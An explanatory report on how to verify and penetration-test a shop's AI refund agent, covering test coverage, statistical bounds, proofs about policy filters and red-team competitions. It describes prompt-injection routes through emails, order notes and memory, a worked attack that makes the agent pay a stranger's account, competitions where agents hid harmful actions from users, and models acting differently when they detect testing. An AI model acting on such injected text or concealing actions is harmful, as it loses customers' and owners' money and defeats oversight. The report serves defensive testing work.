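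The quality of the scenarios limits what this can find. Tuan and Sanyal, who defined the operational envelope, proposed generating the scenarios from the same ontology. Each regulation gives at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should detect a violation, plus cases just above and below any numerical threshold. For the refund limit, those would be requests for $199 and $201.

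Their June 2026 study compared four ways of having a language model write scenarios. In the plainest, the model knew only the agent's role and its industry. In the persona-based method, it combined five types of user with six types of situation. In the third, it received passages of text from the ontology, and in the fourth the structured ontology itself, with 30% of the regulatory constraints held back so that the test was not circular. The study covered three industries in the United States and two in Vietnam, with three repetitions and 30 scenarios in each set:

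4 methods × 5 settings × 3 repetitions × 30 scenarios = 1,800 scenarios

They measured coverage against 125 requirements taken from laws and regulations, counting a requirement as covered if at least one scenario tested it. The structured ontology covered 48.3%, plain prompting about 41%, and the persona-based method 33.1%. The difference between the ontology and the persona-based method was statistically significant. The ontology's advantage over plain prompting, and its smaller advantage over passages of text, were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In Vietnamese banking, plain prompting did slightly better than the ontology.

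The study also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold for classifying bad loans, and checked whether the scenarios exposed them. When run, the ontology's scenarios caught 40% of the faults, while the other methods caught between 48% and 57%. The differences were not significant, so they don't show that the ontology made fault detection worse. When two other models wrote the scenarios, the ontology method caught 51% and 56%.

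These results call for caution because Tuan founded the company that develops the platform under study and designed both the ontology and the checklist. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, also wrote the main set of scenarios and judged all of them. But the paper reports the unfavourable results in full, and the ontology beat the persona-based method again with both of the other models. Models of late 2026 are well ahead of all three and would probably write better tests.

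The absolute results matter more to the shop than the comparison between methods. The best method left more than half of the requirements untested, and every method missed a large share of the planted faults. An agent could pass all of these scenarios and still have the wrong refund limit in its instructions. The shop also has little reason, on this evidence, to buy an elaborate scenario generator before it has tried giving a good model its refund policy and asking for test cases.

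Simulation can still find faults that go unnoticed in normal use. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screened new customers against a sanctions list alongside the bank's normal process. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches. The simulation step then exposed the cause, a faulty setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

The proposed rule for release is harder to defend. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval, and anything lower is rejected. These thresholds are illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. A single pass rate also counts all failures equally, so the rule would let the shop approve an agent that overpaid in one scenario out of 20, even though its specification forbids overpaying.

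### What a clean set of tests rules out

Suppose the refund agent does better than that and passes every test. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails on a single run. The probability of a clean run is 1 − *p*, and if the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, such a streak would be very unlikely. By convention, testers reject any value of *p* that would produce the streak less than 5% of the time, which gives 95% confidence. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

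(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 1%, or about 100 failures a day if the agent handles 10,000 tasks daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs are too few to show that. The shop needs about 30,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, which would still allow one failure a day.

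Judging 30,000 trajectories would be expensive but not unreasonable. AgentPex's evaluation cost about $0.019 and took 139 seconds per trajectory, so 30,000 would cost about $570 and take 48 days one at a time, or far less in parallel. Running the agent would add to the cost.

A single failure raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 runs. Testers often respond by fixing the fault, rerunning the failed case and reporting 300 passes out of 300. This isn't valid because the other 299 runs tested the agent before the fix, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

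The bound also rests on four assumptions, and agent tests can easily break all of them.

**Independent runs.** If the shop runs each of 30 emails ten times, the 300 runs may not be independent. In the worst case, each email always leads to the same outcome, so the 300 runs are equivalent to 30 and the bound is about 10%. Repeating an email measures how much the agent varies, but it can't replace testing new emails.

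The test emails have to resemble a random sample of what customers will send. Even if they do, rare cases get little testing. If one email in 100 asks for more than $200, then 300 test emails contain about three such requests, and three clean runs cannot exclude a failure rate of 63% on them. Testing large requests separately is better. If 300 runs on them are all clean, the upper bound on their failure rate is 1%. Since they make up 1% of emails, the bound for all emails is 1 in 10,000, provided that only large requests can lead to a breach of the limit. The shop would need 30,000 clean runs on randomly sampled emails to establish the same bound. These bounds don't cover an attacker, who doesn't pick emails at random.

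The bound applies only to the model, instructions, tools and settings that the shop tested. It also holds only if the agent behaves the same way with customers as in tests, which it may not do if the model detects that it is being tested.

**An accurate oracle.** An oracle is whatever decides whether a behaviour counts as correct, such as a rule, a program, a person or another model. If it catches only a share *d* of real failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). A judge that catches 10 failures out of 13, as in the small safety sample from ShellBench, would raise the shop's bound from 1% to 1.3%, which is tolerable. The bigger danger is an oracle that never catches a certain kind of failure. For example, an oracle that checks each payment separately will miss every split refund, so *d* is zero for split refunds and no number of clean runs can bound their rate.

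### The oracle problem

Finding a good oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, is often harder than running the tests. In conventional software, a tester can usually write down the expected output and compare the result with it. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent may give several equally acceptable responses to the same request, so the test has to tolerate legitimate variation and still catch real failures. For example, if a customer's photo shows a kettle with a hairline scratch, the agent might reasonably offer a full refund, offer a partial refund or ask for more information.

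Fixed rules can be too strict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a review of 1,302 trajectories of agents that use websites, in which rule-based evaluators undercounted successes. A model as judge can accept an unexpected but valid solution, but it is prone to the errors described above. Checking only the result can miss breaches of procedure, which is how 48 runs that contained them got perfect scores. Checking only the conversation often misses errors in the final state of the database, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. For the refund agent, the payment company's records are a better oracle than the agent's account of what it paid.

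Testers who don't know the correct output for each run can check relations between runs instead. Huo and colleagues recommend this approach, known as metamorphic testing, as a foundation for testing agents. If a shop's agent gives different refunds in response to a polite email and a rude one about the same scratched kettle, the shop knows something is wrong even if it doesn't know the right amount. But this check would miss an agent that makes the same mistake every time, such as refunding every customer twice.

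### Measuring test coverage

A tester also has to decide when there are enough tests. Ordinary software has well-defined measures for this, such as the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. These measures are of little use for an agent, because the code that calls the model may be a short loop that processing a single email executes in full. The behaviour that matters is which tools the agent picks, in what order, and on the basis of which memories and messages.

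According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for testing agents. Teams use their own judgement and may test edge cases, sample trajectories or group similar requests. As a result, two suppliers can both claim thorough testing and mean very different things. In open-source agent projects, only 7% to 8% of tests concern matters such as security, performance and resilience to failures.

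The coverage measure in Tuan and Sanyal's study, the share of requirements with at least one test, is a sensible start because a buyer can understand it and ask which requirements are untested. But a scenario can count as covering a rule without testing it thoroughly. In the main experiment, the method with the highest coverage caught the fewest planted faults. Coverage also depends on which requirements are listed. The shop could write one test for each of its six rules, report 100% coverage, and still not test whether the agent refunds the kettle twice when the payment system times out.

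The shop can also check its tests by planting faults. If it changes the limit in the agent's instructions to $2,000 and the tests still pass, they weren't testing the limit. This directly measures how well the tests catch faults, but only the kinds that somebody thought to plant.

### Proving properties of the filter

Proving properties of large language models themselves is generally infeasible, so recent systems put a filter between the agent and its tools and prove properties of the policy that the filter applies. The model can propose any action, but the filter determines which ones are carried out.

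Rule 6, the limit on total refunds per order, shows how such a proof works. A short program keeps the running total *T* and, unless staff have approved more, lets a payment *x* through only if

*T* + *x* ≤ 200

*T* starts at 0, which is within the limit. No payment can then take *T* over the limit without approval, because the program refuses any that would. So *T* never exceeds $200 without approval, however many payments the agent attempts and whatever the customer writes. For this rule, a ten-line proof gives more assurance than 30,000 test runs. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds if the supplier replaces the model.

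It assumes several things about the world outside the program. Every refund has to pass through the program, and *T* has to be correct, even after a timeout in which the money went out anyway. The program has to handle payments one at a time, because otherwise two payments could both be checked while *T* is still 0. The agent must not be able to record a staff approval itself.

Published systems handle more complicated policies and make more assumptions. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a security request in plain language. A language model writes a policy as a small Python function, along with preconditions that must be true before it runs and postconditions that must be true afterward. The system asks the user about ambiguities and tests the code. A program verifier then tries to prove that whenever the preconditions hold, the function will finish and the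 postconditions will hold. If the proof fails, the system returns the verifier's error to the model for another attempt. Once the agent is running, the function checks each proposed action.

This proves that the code matches the conditions. A model wrote those conditions, so the guarantee depends on a person confirming that they express what the user wanted, as Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge. A model also reads the agent's unstructured data and fills in the values that the function needs. If the email says "two hundred and fifty" and the model fills in 200, the code will approve the wrong amount even though it matches the conditions.

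The results are consistent with this. On a benchmark of rules about who may do what on websites, VeriGuard made the right decision 95% to 97% of the time. The remaining errors presumably came from the conditions or the values. On another benchmark, VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to zero, but so did asking a model whether each action complied. Agents usually completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard, however. Successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the researchers added the proof step, so the experiment doesn't show that the proof made the agents safer.

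*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem small enough to check exhaustively. It describes each proposed action by a fixed set of records with a limited number of values, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A model drafts the policy, and a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula) looks for any combination of records in which the policy would allow something that a safety requirement forbids. The policy needs revision if the solver finds such a combination, and satisfies those requirements in every case if none exists.

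Here too, a model fills in some of the records, and the proof assumes it does so correctly. The proof also assumes that every action passes through the filter before reaching the outside world. The user's original instruction counts as trusted, and attacks arrive through what the agent reads later. That fits an office assistant better than the refund agent, whose instructions arrive in emails from strangers. The shop would have to treat its own standing instructions as the trusted task and every email as untrusted content.

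On one benchmark, with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8.6% of attacks succeeded without the filter and 0.7% with it. The policy had passed all its checks, so the attacks that still succeeded must have exploited something the proof didn't cover. The filter also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 76.7% to 60.0%. With a policy developed on a different benchmark, completion fell to 10.0%. A proof of safety doesn't rule out such a drop, because a policy can satisfy every safety requirement by blocking nearly everything.

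*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that run commands on a computer. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, traces what it does, and translates the trace into abstract actions such as reading, copying or uploading a file. The changes take effect only if a policy allows those actions. The researchers proved seven properties of their policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, including that data labelled secret stays on the local network. The properties hold for sequences of allowed actions of any length. A language model wrote the proofs, but this doesn't make them less reliable, because Lean checks every step.

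The proof covers the abstract actions. It assumes that the translation is faithful, that the operating system, tracing software and network proxy work correctly, and that someone labelled the files correctly. An early version of the translation missed certain ways of linking files, and an agent that the researchers had told to get around the filter succeeded in 40% of its attacks. These attacks did not contradict the proof, which was about the policy rather than the translation. After two rounds of repairs, the success rate fell to zero.

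No filter of this kind can prevent certain failures. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a malicious change to a file it is allowed to edit. The shop's equivalent is a $45 refund to a customer who lied about the crack. A filter that only blocks actions also can't ensure that something eventually happens, so it can't guarantee that every customer gets a reply.

Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their 38 studies that was sound, complete and scalable while preserving both the meaning of the requirements and the agent's usefulness. A sound check never passes a breach, and a complete one never rejects acceptable behaviour. The three filters fit that conclusion, since their proofs are strongest for rules about plain facts, such as an amount or a destination, and weakest where a model first has to interpret text.

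### Five levels of rigour

Tuan and Sanyal rank methods of checking agents from V1 to V5, in order of increasing cost and rigour. The last column below gives the closest match to each level among the methods described here.

| Level | Method | What it offers | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Simulation | Statistical evidence from test cases | The 1,800 scenarios |
| V2 | Probabilistic bounded model checking | A limit on the probability of a breach in runs up to a given length | The 3/*n* bound, as a simple version |
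| V3 | Runtime monitor | Rules enforced on the live agent | Any of the three filters in operation |
| V4 | Bounded model checking | Proof within fixed limits | ActGov's search through all combinations of records |
| V5 | Theorem proving | Proof without such limits | VeriGuard's policy code and Tether's seven properties |

The matches at V4 and V5 are imperfect because Tuan and Sanyal describe these as levels of assurance for agents, whereas the proofs are about policies. They warn that V4 and V5 may be computationally infeasible for agents with many possible states, and their own experiment went no further than V1. A supplier who advertises an agent as "formally verified" has most likely verified the agent's filter. The buyer should ask which properties the proof covers and what could bypass the filter.

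Praxen has no obvious place on the spectrum, since it neither runs the agent nor proves anything, but the higher levels can depend on what it finds. If the refund agent also has a general tool for sending web requests and can read the settings file, it could use the unlimited credential to pay a customer without going through the filter. The proof that refunds never exceed $200 would still be valid, but its assumption that every refund passes through the filter would be false.

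## Penetration testing an agent

Penetration testers look for weaknesses such as a web-request tool that lets the agent get round the refund filter. They start from something an attacker would want, such as the shop's money, and try to get it by any route the shop has agreed to let them use. They are not much interested in how the agent treats ordinary customers.

### What an agent adds to the attack surface

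A system's attack surface is everything an outsider can use to influence it. Before the shop had an agent, its attack surface already included its web server, its staff's passwords and its connection to the payment company. The agent enlarges it because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. If a programmer marks a customer's surname as data, a database won't run it as a command. A language model can only use what it has learned to tell instructions from data, and it sometimes mistakes one for the other.

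Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker tries to make the agent follow their instructions by placing text where the agent will read it. The injection is direct if the attacker writes to the agent as its user, and indirect if the text is in something the agent reads during a task, such as a web page.

The refund agent reads emails, attached photos and order records. The order records are easy to overlook, but they include delivery notes that customers typed at checkout, so an outsider can write text that later reaches the agent through the shop's own lookup tool.

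Attackers can also target an agent through its memory, which Reco, a security vendor, tests alongside user messages and tool outputs. If an email gets the agent to save a false note about the refund policy, the note may mislead the agent weeks later, in a conversation with someone else. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, makes a similar point about shared web pages and documents, where an attacker can plant text once and affect many runs and several agents.

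The harm a successful injection can do depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only write replies might leak someone's order details, while one with a refund tool can also give money away. An attacker can also target an agent through other agents. If the warehouse has its own agent that reports returned goods to the refund agent, an attacker may only need to fool the warehouse agent.

The way text reaches the model also affects how well it resists prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into a message. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this channel is harder to defend because pasted text looks like part of the user's own request,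 while text fetched by a tool is labeled as coming from a tool. If the shop's program copies each email into the user's message, it uses the weaker channel, and its developers probably didn't know they had a choice.

### An engagement on the refund agent

**Scope and permission.** The shop and the testers agree in writing on what the testers may attack, which methods they may use and when. Any supplier whose systems the test touches has to consent too. The testers work on a copy of the agent with invented customers and a fake payment system, because a successful attack on the live agent would move real money. The copy needs the same model, instructions, tools and permissions as the live agent.

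Test environments need their own security. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, tries to break out of its simulated environments before using them and has outsiders try as well. Gray Swan's rules require a human participant to operate each agent under test and bar anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

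The testers imitate an outsider who wants the shop's money and has an email account and an order number from a discarded parcel label. Their test provides little evidence about what a dishonest employee could do, because an employee might be able to edit the agent's instructions.

**Access.** The testers may get more information than the attacker they imitate. If they have the agent's instructions and tool definitions, they can start on the weak points on the first morning, rather than spend what could be several days working out which tools it has. This is less realistic, but a real attacker may have months, and inside information partly makes up for the testers' lack of time. Here, the testers immediately see that the refund tool accepts a destination account, an option the shop added for customers whose cards had expired.

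**Attempts.** The testers write emails to the agent. Some claim the authority of the shop's management, some imitate system messages, and others present the payment as a routine part of the task. The agent ignores most of them or passes them to staff, but one leads it to send $150 to the testers' account, an account unrelated to the order (a breach of rule 3). Staff don't have to approve the payment because it is below $200, and the agent replies with an ordinary confirmation. The testers send the same email 20 times, and it works six times.

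**Evidence.** The testers keep the email, the trajectories, the payment records, the versions of the model and instructions, and the count of six in 20. They should also count the different weaknesses they have found. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many findings may be one attack repeated. For example, 400 successful emails could all exploit the same flaw.

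**Severity.** This depends on how easy the attack is and how much harm it can do. The $200 limit per order means that the attacker needs a fresh order number for each theft, which would keep losses small. But the testers notice that the shop numbers its orders in sequence, so an attacker could guess them. At the success rate the testers saw, 1,000 emails would bring in about $45,000:

1,000 × 0.3 × $150 = $45,000

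Sequential order numbers are a minor flaw on their own. Combined with the email, they make the finding severe.

**Repair and retest.** The shop could add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to ignore emails like this one. That might stop this email, but an attacker could reword it. A better repair removes the refund tool's destination field, so that money can go only to the card used for the purchase. Staff would handle refunds for customers whose cards have expired.

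If the shop only changed the instructions, one clean retest would be weak evidence, because an email that works 30% of the time fails 70% of the time. The testers would need nine clean runs in a row to bring the chance of missing an unfixed flaw below 5% (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). They would also have to try new wordings. If the shop changed the tool, the testers can call it directly with another account number and check that it rejects the request. In both cases they should also send legitimate refund requests, since a repair that blocks every refund would pass the security test.

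### Two public competitions

Companies seldom publish the results of such engagements, so the best public figures come from competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment (2025)* describes a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. The agents were built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. Competitors' goals included making the agents leak private data and carry out forbidden actions. Automated judges assessed the submissions, and human experts handled appeals.

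Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused over 62,000 policy violations. Every model failed repeatedly, and no target behaviour proved safe. When the organisers replayed a selection of strong attacks, most agents broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

Such percentages depend on the denominator. Dividing violations by attempts gives about 3.4%, but the paper's overall success rate is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session, and each session could presumably include several attempts.

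Those models are now old, and so are most of the ones in the next competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports its results. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models using only indirect injection. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, an attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a model judged the reply.

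After removing duplicates, the organisers counted about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although few attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

The rates do not estimate what would happen to a real agent. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which makes the attack easier than most real ones. But the rates also count beginners' clumsy first attempts, and each attack had only one turn, whereas a fraudster can correspond with the refund agent for a week. The number of turns seems to matter, since *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked models differently.

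The competition shows most clearly that attacks carry over well from one model to another. The organisers replayed attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the other models, and the success rate ranged from 44% to 81% depending on the model. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker may therefore attack the shop with a text that somebody else developed for a quite different agent.

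### Later rounds and current models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* lists rounds in the first quarter and in April, June, July and August. The latest round, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios weekly until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it.

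The rounds supply a benchmark that developers use to test new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) gives results for 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The figures for Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest success rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 is also more resistant than Opus 5, and Digital Matters quotes the launch page as saying that Opus 5.5 ties with Fable 5.1 on this benchmark.

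OpenAI uses different tests, so its results can't be compared directly with the figures above. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. For the later GPT-6 Sol, the score in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies that about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded.

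Current models are much harder to hijack than those of 2025. But most of these figures come from existing attacks, and a better attacker can get very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests.

Anthropic's card describes tests of Opus 5 using Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each, Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Also tested on 40 scenarios, this version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Extra safeguards that inspect what tools return cut the success rate to 18.21%, but the attacks still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

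The test favoured the attacker, because Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios it then attacked. Few criminals could practise on an exact copy of the shop's agent. Even so, the 2.68% figure describes only how Opus 5 performed against one attacker.

The same tests also show why a tester needs to test the whole product. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, yet none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. All the successes came through Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks a request, so testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed them.

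### Why a low success rate can still be unsafe

Suppose each attack on the refund agent has a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the March 2026 results. If attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − 0.005)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The chance passes 50% at 139 attempts and 95% at 598. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a persistent attacker could afford that many.

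Measured results don't fit the assumption that attempts are independent well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of strong attacks on that model after one, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 without safeguards when it operated a computer through its screen. The last column below shows the rates expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the rate for one attempt.

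| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |

The measured figures are all lower, probably because an average mixes easy targets with hard ones. If 1% of attempts succeed in half of the scenarios and none succeed in the other half, the average success rate is 0.5%, but 100 attempts per scenario would break only about 32% of scenarios, compared with 39% if every scenario had the average rate. The lower figure is limited reassurance for an organization with a single agent, because that agent may be in the vulnerable half.

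Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who finds an email that works will send it again. In the indirect-injection competition, successes against several models began to rise faster, and Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because people found effective strategies and reused them. Automated attackers do this too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms (2026)*, attacking agents shared a leaderboard, and the more capable ones consulted it more often and converged faster on promising strategies.

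When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. So 0.5% may be only the rate at which an attacker finds an attack that works. On average, the first payment would take 200 emails, but each later one might take about two, because the attacker could reuse the email that worked. 39% is a reasonable first guess at the chance of a break-in within 100 emails, but it doesn't measure how much money the shop would then lose.

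These calculations leave out the chance that the shop notices the attack. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and 200 odd emails about refunds might well attract attention. An attacker can avoid this problem by planting a single document that many runs will read.

### What a clean report supports

If the testers had found nothing, their report would support the claim that two testers, who could read the agent's instructions and tool definitions, spent ten working days trying to extract money or customers' data from this version of the agent by email, and failed. That is useful, especially if the testers were skilled and the report lists what they tried, but it doesn't show that the agent is secure.

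The results of a penetration test depend heavily on who the testers are. In the indirect-injection competition, one of the 464 participants contributed all 63 texts in the most widely successful family, although everyone had the same prizes and scenarios. A shop that hires two testers can't know whether either of them is like that participant.

Running more attack attempts provides only limited assurance that an agent is secure. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 public attempts to hijack it. He accepted that training has made these attacks much harder, but wrote that the failed attempts did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. He advised against deploying an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

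The 3/*n* bound from random testing doesn't apply to attackers, because they choose their inputs, so those 6,000 failures don't show that the success rate is at most 0.05%. If one possible email in a million would make the refund agent pay a stranger, a shop that tests 30,000 randomly chosen customer emails has about a 3% chance of finding one. Its estimate of the agent's failure rate with ordinary customers would be accurate. But an attacker who finds such an email will send nothing else, and the agent could fail on 50% of that attacker's emails while almost never failing on everyone else's.

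A clean result also applies only to the setting tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. However, the stronger version of Shade later succeeded against the same model in all 40 coding scenarios. The refund agent is neither a browser nor a coding agent, so the shop can't assume that either result applies to it.

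Attackers also improve. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK AI Security Institute had built. Models with such skills can also help legitimate testers, but a penetration test report describes only how well the agent resisted the attack methods in use when it was tested.

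The agent changes too. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If the shop had commissioned a test of an agent running on Fable 5.1 in October and then upgraded, the clean report would have described an agent the shop no longer used.

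## What verification and penetration testing each find that the other misses

Verification and penetration testing differ on five points that determine which flaws each is likely to miss. They look similar from the outside because in both, somebody sends emails to a copy of the refund agent and writes a report. A shop with a small budget might therefore reasonably buy only one.

| | Verification | Penetration test |
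|---|---|---|
| Where the test cases come from | The rules in the specification | What an attacker would want, within the agreed scope |
| What counts as failure | The agent breaks a rule, or nothing reliable stops it from doing so | The testers get something they shouldn't |
| When testing stops | When every rule has a verdict | When the agreed time runs out |
| What the report contains | Every rule, with a verdict, evidence and any fix | Each weakness, how severe it is and how easy it is to exploit |
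| What a clean result means | The verifier found no breach of these rules in the evidence | These testers found no way in with the time and access they had |

The source of the test cases can greatly affect the results. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested agents with written airline policies against two kinds of simulated customer. The first simply asked for something the policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. The second was a team of models that had read the policy. One model identified the rules that blocked the request, another planned a false story, a third listed facts to withhold, and the last held the conversation. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out the forbidden action in 42.5% of runs with the first kind of customer and 70.0% with the second.

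GPT-4o is an old model and current ones are much harder to fool, so these percentages are out of date. The gap still shows that a verifier who simulates only honest customers can miss failures. A well-known stock attack, which tells the model that it can "Do Anything Now", succeeded only 35.0% of the time, no better than asking. The two differed by six runs out of 80, which may be chance. Testers who relied on stock attacks would have underestimated the danger from a customer who had read the policy.

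A specification has a finite number of rules, so a verifier can finish, but only in the sense of having checked every rule. A penetration tester has no such endpoint because an attacker could write an unlimited number of emails.

The reports suit different readers. The rule-by-rule report in Open Agent AI Security's *Praxen — Specification* shows the shop which rules lack a satisfactory control. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* calls for a summary of the risks that non-technical readers can follow, and enough detail for the technical team to decide what to fix first. That kind of report would not naturally include a rule the testers never tested.

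Guidance reproduced by Cybertzar gives slightly more weight to clean penetration tests. It says a well-scoped test can give confidence that the tested components follow good practice and have no common or publicly known vulnerabilities on the day of the test. This works well for the shop's web server, since there are public lists of web server flaws, but less well for the agent, because an attacker can reword a known attack into one that nobody has listed.

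### Four kinds of flaw in the refund agent

Flaws differ in whether they break one of the shop's written rules and whether it takes an attacker to trigger them. The shop has to respond differently to each of the four combinations.

The unlimited payment credential can lead to a broken rule even without an attacker. If a customer writes that the kettle cost 45.00, the agent could drop the decimal point and send $4,500. A verifier can find the missing limit by reading the settings file. Penetration testers could miss it because the model may have refused every large payment they asked for. If they have seen the settings, they may well mention the credential, but not as a successful attack. Rule 2 already forbids the payment, so the specification needs no change, but the agent needs a credential capped at $200.

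An agent can obey every written rule and still lose money to a thief. Rule 3 and the repaired rule 5 both forbid the $150 payment to the testers, but if the shop had written neither, a verifier would pass the run because the agent kept to all the other rules.

The shop should change the specification first. Once the specification specifies who receives a refund, the shop can remove the destination field from the refund tool, and every later verification will check that the field is still absent. If the shop repaired only the tool, a developer might restore the field to help customers whose cards had expired.

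The shop's full set of six rules still leaves an opening of this kind. A customer can receive an undamaged kettle and write that it arrived cracked. Nakash and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which the attacker falsely claims to have bought travel insurance and hopes that the agent won't check. The shop could add a rule requiring customers to return the goods. It could also decide to accept a few false claims rather than annoy honest customers, and leave the specification and the agent unchanged.

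With rule 3 in force, the $150 payment both breaks a rule and rewards an attacker, so either verification or penetration testing can find the flaw. The verifier sees from the tool definition that the refund tool accepts any account and that nothing enforces the rule. Finding this takes little effort and shows exactly where the fault is. The testers learn that one email works in six of 20 attempts and that guessable order numbers could raise the loss to $45,000, which shows how urgent the repair is. The specification is already right, so the shop changes the tool.

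Neither verification nor penetration testing is likely to find the double refund for the kettle after the payment system's timeout. No rule forbids it, so the agent would pass verification even in a simulated scenario with a slow payment system, and a penetration tester working from outside presumably can't slow that system down on demand. The shop will probably learn of the double refund from its accountant. The shop should then add a rule to the specification that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid, and change the agent to give each refund a reference number, so that the payment company recognises a second attempt and doesn't pay again.

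### Exabeam's argument for a separate check

Flaws like the unlimited credential are central to an argument that Exabeam (2026) made when it released Praxen in June. The company introduced "Agent Behavior Verification" as a new security discipline. Its argument has three steps:

1. Existing security tools look for vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that somebody can exploit.
2. An agent can do damage with permissions that contain no vulnerability.
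3. Somebody therefore has to check separately whether the agent's permissions, tools and controls fit the role it is supposed to perform.

The conclusion depends on the second step, which the announcement leaves largely implicit. The announcement also claims that vulnerability scanning and red teaming test agents "during runtime" and so leave organisations without a practical check before release.

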